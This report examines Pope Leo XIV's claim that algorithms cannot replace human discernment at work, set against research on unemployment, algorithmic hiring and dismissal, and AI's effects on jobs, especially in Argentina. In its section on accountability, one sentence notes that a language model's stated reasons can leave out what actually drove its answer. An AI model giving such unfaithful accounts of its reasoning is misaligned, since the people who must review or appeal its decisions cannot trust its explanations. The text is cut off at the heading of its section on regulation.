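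The case for a basic income finds surprising support in *Rerum novarum*. Leo XIII thought a free agreement could not make a low wage just, because the poor must work to live. A sufficient basic income would remove that necessity. By his reasoning, wages would then be much closer to a matter of free agreement, and work might come nearer to the "free choice" he associated with life before the Fall. Catholic teaching on property also supports the case. In paragraph 65 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV says that the goods of the earth are for everyone and extends the principle to "immaterial and cultural goods". An advocate could easily argue that these include AI systems trained on centuries of human writing, and that everybody should receive a dividend from them.

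The Church rejects income as a substitute for work, but it has not rejected basic income. Francis wrote to popular movements at Easter 2020 that it might be time to consider a universal basic wage. In his book *Let Us Dream* later that year, he supported exploring a basic income, partly because it would let people refuse employment terms that trap them in poverty. Leo's objection in paragraph 149 concerns help for the poor, however, which is different from a payment that everyone receives by right. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and few of them would describe it as charity.

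Leo gives a better reply in paragraph 162, where he denies that an economy can create wealth first and leave justice to whoever distributes it afterwards. A person who only receives a transfer has no say in what people make or how they make it. Basic-income supporters can answer that most employees have no say now either. Leo also replies that people need to be needed, and that no payment, however generous, can meet that need. Russell and Weeks would agree that people have this need but deny that only employers can meet it. This is partly a question of fact, and researchers have studied it.

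### What unemployment does to people

The most famous study took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930 and left most families without work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, who published their results in 1933, found that the villagers did less than before, though they had expected that people with so much free time might use it. Loans from the village library fell by about half, though borrowing had become free, and men took longer to cross the main street because they kept stopping. Jahoda later concluded that employment provides more than money, including a structure for the day, regular contact with people outside the family, and a part in shared purposes. Her list is very close to Leo's in paragraph 154. But the villagers were also extremely poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

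Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed the same German men over several years in the 1980s and compared their satisfaction with life before and after they lost their jobs. It fell sharply, by far more than the drop in income could explain. Many studies in other countries have since found the same pattern. These findings strongly support the claim that unemployment does harm beyond the loss of income, at least in societies where most adults work or want to.

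An experiment in Bangladesh also supports this view. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps where there was little to do. Some received paid work, some received the same amount of money without work, and some received neither. Employment improved people's psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. The setting is extreme, and people confined to a camp have few of the alternatives to work that post-work writers have in mind. Even so, the result suggests that the value of a job is more than its wage.

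Other findings support the critics. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they reached retirement, even though they still had no work and their lives hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that they were no longer failing to do what others expected of them. Andrew Clark (2003) found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also unemployed. If shame causes much of the damage, a society could reduce that damage by changing what it expects of people, as Weeks proposes.

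People also appear to need only a small amount of work. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that British people who moved from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less gained about as much in mental health as those who went full-time. This fits Russell's four-hour day better than the ordinary working week, but it does not support having no work at all. Job quality also makes a large difference. In an Australian study, Peter Butterworth and colleagues (2011) found that unemployed people who moved into the worst jobs ended up with poorer mental health than those who stayed unemployed.

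Finland came closest to testing the policy itself. In 2017 and 2018 it paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month with no conditions. Recipients worked slightly more than a comparison group and later reported greater satisfaction with life, though the satisfaction result is uncertain because few people answered the survey. The sum was too small to live on comfortably, so the trial provides little evidence about life without any need to work.

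The studies support Leo's claim about the harm but don't settle whether his explanation of it is right. The German retirement result and the Rohingya experiment suggest different causes, and both may well be at work. None of this research could measure dignity in the ontological sense.

### A clerk on full pay for life

Suppose an insurance company in Buenos Aires employs a 45-year-old clerk to check claims. The company buys software that checks them just as well, then sends her home on full pay, with raises, for the rest of her life. She did not ask for this, but she is free to take another job or do anything else she likes. Few companies would do this, but the example is useful because it removes lost income from the dispute.

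Someone who counts only income and free time would say she has lost nothing and gained about forty hours a week. A libertarian would reach a similar verdict, because her job was an agreement that either side could end and the company has done far more than it had to. If she is unhappy, that is a misfortune, and she has the time and money to do something about it.

Van Parijs would probably say that the clerk now has the freedom everyone should have. He would object that it is a favour from one company, and that the woman who cleaned the same office for a contractor got nothing. Weeks might point to the first time somebody asks the clerk what she does for a living. Her loss of standing is real, but it comes from other people treating a job as proof of worth.

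A trade unionist would worry that the clerk has lost her bargaining power. When the company needed clerks, she and her colleagues could stop work and it would have to negotiate. Now it needs nothing from her, and if it goes bankrupt or breaks its promise, she can go to court but can't strike.

On the Catholic view, her inborn worth has not changed, but she has lost a place where she worked with colleagues and used her judgement and effort for people who needed their claims paid. Her salary cannot make up for this, because it is something she receives, and part of what she lost was the chance to give. The company also decided, without asking her, that her contribution was worth nothing beyond its output. The Catholic view gives a coherent account of this loss, which the income view leaves out entirely.

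It becomes weaker if she then does well. Suppose she nurses her father, keeps the accounts of a neighbourhood kitchen and is busier than before. She is working by John Paul II's definition, and a Catholic would have trouble finding a grave wound in her life, though the company might still have treated her wrongly. If she instead drifts as the men of Marienthal did, Leo's description fits her closely. The research suggests that her chances depend a good deal on whether she and her neighbours come to see her as retired or as unemployed, and seeing her as retired would be easier at 64 than at 45.

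They would also depend on how many others were in her position. In a town where most people had lost their jobs to software but still received full pay, much of the shame would probably fade. It is harder to predict whether they would find other ways to be useful to each other. Neither earlier case is a good test of this, because Marienthal's families were too poor and the Finnish payments ended after two years.

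## Whether an algorithm can replace human judgement at work

The example of the insurance clerk assumed that software could check claims as well as she did. Leo's sentence in Buenos Aires, that the algorithm cannot replace human discernment, seems to question assumptions of that kind. It can mean at least three things:

- Machines are unable to judge as well as people.
- Machines should not make certain decisions, even where they judge better.
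- A decision about a person needs someone whom that person can question and hold to account.

The demand for accountability is compatible with letting a machine do most of the work.

The wording of the sentence suggests that Leo meant more than the claim about ability, and so do some of his other remarks. According to NoticiasNet's *León XIV alertó sobre los riesgos de la IA en el trabajo* (2026), he also said that public authorities "must see to it that this does not happen". If "this" includes the replacement of discernment, he must have thought such replacement possible, or there would be nothing to prevent. NoticiasNet takes it to mean mass job losses, which is at least as natural a reading. (Either way, the line is better support for El Pregonero's report that he wanted the authorities to act on technology.) Perfil's *El papa León XIV apoyó seis iniciativas para afrontar el impacto*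 (2026) paraphrases a warning he gave in September against delegating to algorithms decisions that belong to human conscience. Who a decision belongs to is a separate question from who would make it best. The title of Perfil's commentary on the speech, *El Papa León XIV le puso un límite al algoritmo* (2026), also presents the sentence as a limit that he set.

### Discernment and prediction

Suppose a supermarket is hiring a cashier, and software uses the records of past employees to estimate that one applicant has a 30 per cent chance of leaving within six months. That is a prediction, an estimate of something unknown based on known data. The manager still has to decide whether 30 per cent is too high, whether to count the two years the applicant spent nursing her mother, and whether to give her a chance anyway. Deciding those questions takes discernment, and the manager must also answer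 for the result. If the supermarket automatically rejects everyone above 25 per cent, it treats the prediction as a decision, and nobody considers her circumstances.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made a similar distinction in *Prediction Machines* (2018), on economic rather than theological grounds. They defined judgement as working out what each possible outcome is worth, and expected it to become more valuable as prediction got cheaper.

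In paragraph 150 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo quotes *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published in the last months of Francis's papacy. *Antiqua et Nova* says that most AI systems find patterns in large datasets and use them to "predict" outcomes. Its account of human intelligence comes from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reason, which works out a conclusion step by step, from intellect, which directly grasps the truth that reasoning starts from. One of its examples is an artisan who sees a form in raw material that other people miss. In paragraph 46 the note quotes Francis, who said that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", while people can also decide in their hearts. In paragraph 39 it says that only a human being is a moral agent, someone who acts freely and accepts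 the consequences.

The Vatican is less consistent about what machines may one day do. It writes in paragraph 32 that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves room for a later system that can. In the next paragraph it rules such a system out, arguing that no device working only with data could match what people learn from an illness or a reconciliation. The first claim is about the technology of early 2025 and may already be out of date. No test result could refute the second, but it doesn't show that a decision-maker without those experiences would pick the wrong cashier.

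### How well machines judge

Formulas often predicted outcomes more accurately than experts long before modern AI. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and psychology. The mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found a larger gap in hiring. When a formula combined the information about applicants, its scores had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts combined the information in their heads.

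Forecasting contests address the objection that formulas work only on narrow, repetitive questions. Their questions range over politics, business and technology, and forecasters have to find and weigh the evidence themselves. In October 2025 people were still ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record, and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened, so lower is better. The gap likely closed in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which is based on the institute's own test.

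Professional forecasters and the best bots scored about the same in two comparisons by Metaculus, a forecasting website. The spring round used questions about events from January to May 2026, and the summer round used questions from May to August. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer round, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring round, but a year before that it was 20 points.

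Parity on some ForecastBench questions is weak evidence of independent judgement, because forecasters can see the current prediction-market price, which already sums up what many bettors think. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters there did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it, so most would have done better by copying it. The Metaculus tie does not depend on ForecastBench.

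As a claim about prediction, "the algorithm cannot replace human discernment" is false for a good deal of work and is becoming false for more. The prediction contests don't show whether machines weigh individual cases well, because every contest question is answered within months. There is no such answer to whether a warehouse worker's third late arrival justifies dismissing him, so no score can prove that managers judge such cases well either.

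### Screening job applicants

Hiring software turns CVs, test answers or recorded interviews into a score, a ranking or a shortlist. The best-known failure is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Its engineers trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) gave three language models real CVs under different names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of comparisons, and names associated with women in 11 per cent. Those models are now old, but employers have no reason to assume that newer ones are free of the problem.

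Research on the obvious remedy, having a person check the results, is discouraging because reviewers can overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and let managers overrule the results. Managers who did so more often ended up with employees who left sooner. In a later experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose applicants with the help of an AI that was secretly biased. When the bias was severe, participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

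Having AI interview applicants while people decide whom to hire has worked better. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, some interviewed by AI and others by a person. Human recruiters, who made the decision in every case, made 12 per cent more job offers after AI interviews, and the people hired were more likely to be in the job a month later. The software was better at drawing out useful information.

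### Setting shifts for delivery riders

A delivery platform's software offers orders to riders and sets their places in the queue for the best working hours, based on each rider's location, the expected demand and the rider's record of turning up and accepting orders. Much of this needs no discernment. If two riders are equally far from a pizzeria, it hardly matters who gets the order, and a human dispatcher would be slower and might have favourites.

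The queue for booking sessions is more serious because it affects what a rider can earn. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking system in Italy was discriminatory. Riders who missed a booked session or cancelled it late lost their place whatever the reason, so a rider who was ill or on strike fell as far as one who had overslept. The system counted absences correctly, so a test of accuracy would not have found the fault in treating them all alike.

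A reviewer could have added the reason for the absence, which the software did not collect. But once the company knew that reasons mattered, it could also have added a button for illness to the software. There are few public measurements of how often these systems misjudge riders, mainly because the platforms hold the data. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, 2.6 million euros, partly because riders had no proper way to contest an automated decision or reach a person about it.

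### Dismissal by an automated score

Schools in Houston, Texas, used software that compared pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier results and attributed any difference to the teacher. The district used low scores as grounds for ending contracts. Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang (2010) estimated that when officials use scores of this type to pick out teachers who differ from the average, the error rate is about 25 per cent with three years of data and 35 per cent with one. The Houston teachers could not check their own scores because the company that produced them treated its method as a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge let their case go to trial on the ground that this might deny them due process, and the district settled.

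A human reviewer is most valuable in this case, provided they actually examine the decision. In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old Glovo rider, died after a collision during a delivery in Florence. Soon afterwards, Glovo sent him an automated message saying it had closed his account for breaking the company's terms. Anyone who had looked into why he stopped working would have cancelled the message. But employers can also appoint reviewers in name only. When drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud sued in the Netherlands, the company said its staff had examined their cases. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

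Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. A reviewer needs time, information that the software lacks and the power to overrule it. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. Whether this helps workers will depend on how many accounts each reviewer must review per hour.

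### Should people decide even when machines judge better?

The Vatican defends the moral claim most firmly in medicine. Paragraph 74 requires that a person always make the decisions about a patient's treatment. Paragraph 70 sets a softer rule for work in general, under which AI should "assist, not replace, human judgment".

Rules that require human judgement can harm people when software makes fewer mistakes. Suppose software wrongly rejects 5 of every 100 qualified applicants and a human recruiter wrongly rejects 15. A company that insists on the recruiter would turn away ten more qualified people, who could fairly object that having a human decide did not benefit them.

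The best answer is in paragraph 94, which quotes Francis's warning that nobody should use a person's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change. A prediction about an applicant is based on many people with similar records. It may be right about the group and still fail to account for someone who has just stopped drinking, whom a manager can decide to trust despite the prediction. A programmer could write some forgiveness into the software, for example by ignoring anything more than two years old, and current language models can read a letter that explains a bad year. Software could therefore probably imitate the manager's choice, but it could not take a risk on the man, because it has nothing to lose if he lets the company down. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of dismissals and other decisions that closely affect a person's livelihood, but very little reason to keep them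 in charge of assigning pizza deliveries.

Of the arguments for human judgement, the demand for accountability holds up best against the evidence. However accurate the software is, some dismissals will be wrong, and the workers affected will want an explanation and someone to correct the mistake. A language model can produce an explanation, but Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that the reasons a model gives can leave out what drove its answer. People do this too, but a labour court can cross-examine a manager who gives a false reason, and the employer can sack that manager. In paragraph 44, the Vatican places ultimate responsibility on the human decision-makers. That rule allows software to rank applicants or riders, provided that an identifiable person answers for the ranking and can reverse it. It also rules out appointing a junior employee to take the blame for a system she can't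 control. Milei's proposal for companies run by AI systems raises the further problem of who would answer for decisions if no person were in charge.

### The objection that people are no better

Defenders of algorithms can fairly object that these criticisms compare real software with idealised managers. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names heard back about 2 percentage points less often than equally qualified applicants with white names. Real applicants seldom find out why they were rejected, and a manager who dislikes someone can give a respectable reason. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software is easier to investigate. An auditor can change the name on a CV, run it through the software again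 and compare the scores, but can't repeat the test on a manager who remembers the first CV.

This is a strong objection to the claim that people judge better, and it justifies using software to check on managers. It is weaker against the demand for accountability. Auditors can investigate an algorithm only if its owner lets them, and in Houston the owner did not. A mistake in software can also affect more employers. A prejudiced manager shuts an applicant out of one shop, but if every supermarket chain in Buenos Aires bought the same screening product, one mistake could shut her out of all of them. The objection does establish that employers owe workers reasons and a way to appeal, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Leo could easily accept that, because his complaint at the UCA about workers valued only for their efficiency applies as much to a foreman who times his workers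 as to an app.

### Presence and effort

Leo also said that the algorithm cannot replace the intrinsic value of the worker's physical presence (*presencialidad*) and effort. The Vatican makes the more practical argument that presence improves certain services. It says that leaving patients to deal with a machine would risk worsening the loneliness of illness (paragraph 73), and that a teacher's physical presence creates a relationship AI cannot copy (paragraph 79).

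The evidence on care supports part of this. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by people, but the same replies worked less well when readers learned that an AI had written them. Readers wanted a good reply, but they also wanted somebody to have taken the trouble to write it, which is close to what Leo meant by the value of effort. Much care is also physical, and a sympathetic text does little for a frail man who needs washing.

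The evidence on teaching is more mixed. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than in a well-run class. Those students were adults who had chosen the subject and knew how to study. A seven-year-old learning to read and to sit next to other children needs much more from a teacher than explanations.

In other jobs, the worker's presence makes little difference to the service. A pensioner can be paid correctly whether the payroll clerk works in the office or at home. Many workers also prefer to go in less often. Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang (2024) ran an experiment with 1,612 employees of a Chinese travel company, in which those who worked from home two days a week performed as well as the rest and were a third less likely to quit. For some disabled people, remote work is the only practical way into a job.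 If Leo meant *presencialidad* in its everyday sense, as the opposite of remote work, he was wrong to treat it as valuable in every job.

Shop work lies somewhere in between. Jumbo, a Dutch supermarket chain, opened a slow checkout in 2019 for customers who want to chat, many of them old and living alone, and later opened more in many other branches. Those customers come partly for the cashier, but a customer in a hurry would probably prefer a self-checkout machine.

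## What the evidence shows about AI and jobs

A cashier can lose her job to a self-checkout machine without total employment falling, if the supermarket or its customers spend the savings on something else that needs labour. Testing Leo's warning requires knowing how many jobs AI and automation put at risk, which ones, and whether rules would save them.

### Why the effect on jobs is not fixed in advance

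Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), set out what happens when a machine takes over some of them. People lose those tasks, which reduces the demand for labour. Production also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more, and firms then need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Over time, firms also create new tasks for people. The net effect depends on the size of each change.

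Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees who work 40 hours a week. Each client file takes four hours, two for entering data and two for advising the client, so the firm completes 1,000 files a week. It then buys software that enters the data.

| Situation | Files per week | Hours of human work per file | Employees needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the software | 1,000 | 4 | 100 |
| Software, same demand | 1,000 | 2 | 50 |
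| Software, demand up 60 per cent | 1,600 | 2 | 80 |
| Software, demand up 60 per cent, one hour of new work per file | 1,600 | 3 | 120 |

The same software can therefore cut half the jobs or add a fifth. If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its price halves. The effect on sales depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. The firm sells 2^*e* times as many files with half the labour in each, so employment changes by a factor of 2^(*e* − 1). Employment grows if *e* is above 1 and shrinks if *e* is below 1. A 60 per cent rise in demand corresponds to an *e* of about 0.68, so only 80 people keep their jobs until the new work appears.

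David Autor and colleagues (2024) estimated that about six in ten Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. But those kinds of work emerged over almost eighty years, and the people who lost the old jobs were often not the ones who got the new ones. Even in the last row of the table, a data-entry clerk who was there at the start might not be among the 120 employees.

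### How many jobs are exposed

Exposure to AI measures how many of a job's tasks AI could do or assist with. It does not measure jobs lost. In the accounting example, every employee has the same exposure in all three rows with the software.

In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published its most detailed global estimate of how exposed jobs are to generative AI. Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and colleagues started with almost 30,000 tasks from a list of occupations. They asked workers how far AI could automate a sample of the tasks, had experts review the scores, and used a language model to extend the scores to the rest. They found that one worker in four worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure, and one in three in rich countries. The highest category, where AI could do most of the tasks, included 3.3 per cent of workers. Most jobs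 in that category were clerical, and clerical work employs a larger share of women than of men, so the category included 4.7 per cent of employed women and 2.4 per cent of employed men.

Gmyrek, Hernan Winkler and Santiago Garganta (2024) estimated for the ILO and the World Bank that 26 to 38 per cent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean are exposed to AI, but that only 2 to 5 per cent are at risk of full automation. Another 8 to 14 per cent could become more productive with AI. Nearly half of the workers in those jobs could not benefit because they lacked a computer or a good internet connection at work. Poor infrastructure thus delays the gains more than the losses, since the jobs most open to automation are mostly in offices that are already online.

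These scores depend on what AI could do when the researchers made them, and the ILO revised its first index after two years. They also leave out cost, law and customers' preferences. For example, a notary's tasks may be easy to automate even in a country where the law allows only notaries to perform them.

### What AI does to output

In a well-known workplace study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed about 5,200 customer-support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant. With it, they resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Beginners improved the most, and the best agents hardly improved.

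Programmers are now the most useful group to study because they have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before the company accepts them. The number per developer roughly doubled, with larger gains among developers who used AI more. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed did not rise.

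Over the months for which He and colleagues had spending data, pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, while spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending figures understate the full cost because they leave out one of the main tools and the time people spent on engineering and review. A company in that position gets more code from the same staff but also has a large new bill, which it might pay by hiring fewer people.

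AI can also increase the amount of code written without a matching increase in useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This is probably because people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users. While those steps take human time, a large gain in coding produces a much smaller gain across the whole job. That protects programmers for now, but the lack of a matching rise in downloads is a bad sign for their employment later, because the optimistic rows of the accounting table depend on customers wanting more software.

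### What has happened to employment

The strongest evidence of harm concerns young people in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not suffer a similar fall. In a 2026 version, employment of the young group was 19 per cent below the level it would have reached by keeping pace, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two percentages come from somewhat different comparisons, so the difference between them does not reliably measure how fast the gap is growing.

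Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have hurt young programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers who were more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, then repeated the analysis without technology companies, and still found a gap. This makes AI a likely cause, though a firm that is short of money may also cut junior office jobs first for reasons unrelated to AI.

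Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) examined CVs and vacancies covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to build generative AI into its business. After adoption, these firms employed fewer junior staff relative to other firms, while their number of senior staff continued to grow. Most of the difference came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

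Other researchers have found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1 per cent two years after ChatGPT appeared. Users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time. Denmark's records are unusually good, but the data end in 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

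Researchers also disagree about whether young people find it harder to enter exposed jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* uses a monthly US household survey that follows the same people from month to month. Each month, 2.65 per cent of 22- to 25-year-olds without a job moved into the most exposed fifth of occupations, and this rate hardly changed relative to that of 30- to 49-year-olds. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), economists at the AI company Anthropic, used the same survey and reported that young people's entry into exposed jobs fell by about 14 per cent, a change barely distinguishable from chance. They found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

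The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first has a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 28 per cent to a rise of about 31 per cent. The survey includes too few young people in exposed jobs to detect a moderate effect. ADP's data set is much larger but covers only ADP's customers.

Large losses in one group can also barely change national totals. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 3 per cent of all employment, a 19 per cent fall would reduce the total by less than 0.6 per cent, even if none of those who lost jobs found another. The research so far suggests that AI has probably made it harder to start a career in some office occupations, at least in the United States, but has not caused mass unemployment. Leo's phrase "can put at risk" is consistent with this evidence, though his reference to "so many jobs" is still a forecast.

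### Argentina's labour market

Argentina differs from the countries in these studies in ways that affect both the size of the risk and how it would show up. La Arena's *El país que recibe al Papa* (2026) reports unemployment of 7.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and, like Rivas, a 45 per cent share of informal work. Unemployment was higher among young people, at 17.1 per cent for women and 14.1 per cent for men. In greater Rosario, an industrial and port area, the rate for all ages was 11.5 per cent.

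Informal workers, such as those who collect cardboard from the streets of La Plata, are mostly safe from direct replacement by a language model, but they could suffer indirectly. An Argentine clerk who loses a registered job often cannot afford to stay unemployed, and may drive for an app or sell goods from home. Job losses from AI might therefore increase informal work and push down the earnings of people who already depend on it, while barely raising the unemployment rate.

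Good figures on how many Argentine firms use AI are scarce. In the European Union, about 20 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used it in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Argentina's share is probably lower, since its firms have had less access to credit and equipment. Lower use at home does not fully protect Argentine workers, because the country sells around nine billion dollars' worth of software, customer support and accounting a year to clients abroad. A programmer in Córdoba can lose work because a client in Texas has bought an AI tool.

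If the regional estimate of 2 to 5 per cent holds for Argentina's 9.4 million registered jobs, roughly 190,000 to 470,000 of them are open to full automation. The true number may be higher, since registered jobs include most of the country's office work. This is an estimate of what AI could do, and some of those jobs will survive because automating them costs too much.

### CEPA's count of 465,811 lost jobs

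The top of that range happens to be close to the number of jobs that the research centre CEPA says Argentina has already lost under Milei. CEPA published its figure in a report addressed to the Pope, *La Argentina que recibe al Papa* ("The Argentina that receives the Pope"). The report compares how many workers were insured against workplace accidents in November 2023 and in July 2026, using records from the state body that supervises this insurance. Employers must buy it for their registered staff.

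The number of jobs at firms and other organisations fell from 9,857,173 to 9,419,562, according to Primera Fuente's *Se perdieron casi 1.000 empleadores durante el mes de julio* (2026). That is a loss of 437,611 jobs, or 4.4 per cent, the same figure that Diario Junio's *El último informe de CEPA muestra un deterioro constante de las variables* (2026) cites from CEPA. The other 28,200 in the total were registered domestic workers. The number of employers fell by 32,290 over the same period.

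Correo misleadingly described the 465,811 as private jobs, a mistake that comes from CEPA. The number is best understood as a count of registered employees of all kinds. CEPA's *Análisis de la dinámica laboral y de empleadores* (2026), an earlier edition that starts from the same 9,857,173 jobs, also labels its total "private", but its table of sectors includes public administration, which had lost 88,864 jobs by December 2025, more than any other sector.

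CEPA's count of private job losses varies widely with the records it uses. *Mercado de Trabajo Cuarto Trimestre 2025* (CEPA, 2026), which uses data from the government's labour secretariat, reports a loss of 200,941 private registered jobs up to December 2025. Using the insurance records, CEPA found a "private" loss of 324,691 for the same months.

The social security system, SIPA, provides separate official figures. Punto Biz's *El empleo registrado volvió a caer en julio* (2026) puts the fall in private registered employees at almost 266,000 by July 2026. Página 12's *Desde que asumió Milei, se perdieron más de 370 mil puestos* (2026) puts the fall in all registered jobs at more than 370,000, in line with Rivas's figure for a month later. Academic researchers Maurizio, Beccaria and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for private employment in *Panorama del empleo asalariado formal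 y de las remuneraciones*, counting 241,000 lost jobs by May, according to M24Digital's *Estudio de la UBA* (2026).

| Source of the data | Coverage | Up to | Fall since November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident insurance (CEPA) | Private, public and domestic employees | July 2026 | 465,811 |
| Social security (Rivas) | Private, public and domestic employees | August 2026 | 386,200 |
| Social security (Punto Biz) | Private employees | July 2026 | almost 266,000 |
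| Official data (Maurizio and colleagues) | Private employees | May 2026 | 241,000 |

The first two rows have roughly the same coverage, so most of the gap between them must come from differences in the records. For the private sector alone, 266,000 is the better figure for jobs lost. That is still a heavy loss, and about half of it, 134,500 jobs, came in the twelve months to July 2026.

In its March report, CEPA attributes these losses to the end of subsidies, looser labour rules, lower investment in traditional industries and a possible shift of workers into informal jobs. It attributes none of them to AI. It doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed, but the pattern across sectors supports its general diagnosis. By December 2025, public administration, construction, manufacturing and transport had together lost 298,116 jobs, slightly more than the total net loss at firms and other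 organisations. Generative AI doesn't do manual construction work, and the government cut its own staff deliberately. Perfil's *Empleo en rojo* (2026) likewise reports that industry and construction accounted for nearly six in ten of the formal jobs lost.

AI could most plausibly have replaced people in finance, professional services, information and communications, and administrative services. In CEPA's table, these sectors lost 42,471 jobs between them, about 14 per cent of the total net loss. AI cannot have caused all of those losses, since the same recession hit banks and law firms too. But factories and shops also employ clerks, and the table does not show whether AI replaced any of them. Jobs in information and communications, which includes software, fell by 1.9 per cent, less than the average of 3 per cent.

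Argentina had about as many private formal jobs in May 2026 as in July 2016, according to M24Digital's report on the study by Maurizio and colleagues. The country had thus gone almost ten years without lasting growth in these jobs, and for most of that time generative AI could not have been the cause.

### The government's reply

Milei's ministers accept that registered employment has fallen but deny that Argentina has an employment problem. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, said so four days after the Pope's speech and claimed that the country had created 500,000 jobs, according to Nuevo Diario Web's *Para Sturzenegger, Argentina no tiene un problema de empleo* (2026). He had given his fullest explanation in an August newspaper column, quoted in La Arena's *"Es cierto": Sturzenegger reconoció la pérdida de empleo formal* (2026). He suggested that many people had moved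 to the *monotributo*, a simplified tax scheme for the self-employed, after Congress widened it. He described the scheme as more flexible, with lower taxes, and said the trend began in 2012. In October, Julio Cordero, the labour secretary, also played down the losses and urged employers to apply the government's new labour law, according to Galarza's *Julio Cordero defendió la reforma laboral a pesar de las estadísticas negativas* (2026).

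This reply is partly right. CEPA's own figures to December 2025 show 159,501 more people in the *monotributo*, equal to about four-fifths of the private registered jobs lost, so the number of registered jobs lost is not the number of people without work. But the 500,000 new jobs are not equivalent to the old ones. In *Más argentinos trabajan, menos lo hacen en blanco*, Muñoz (2026) examined the official statistics behind the claim and found that almost all the growth was in self-employment. Some of those people chose to be self-employed, while others do the same work as before for the same company, without severance pay or paid holidays. The totals don't show how many are in that position.

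Neither side brought up AI in this exchange, so the Pope's warning and the job figures that newspapers printed beside it concern different causes.

### Would regulation save jobs?

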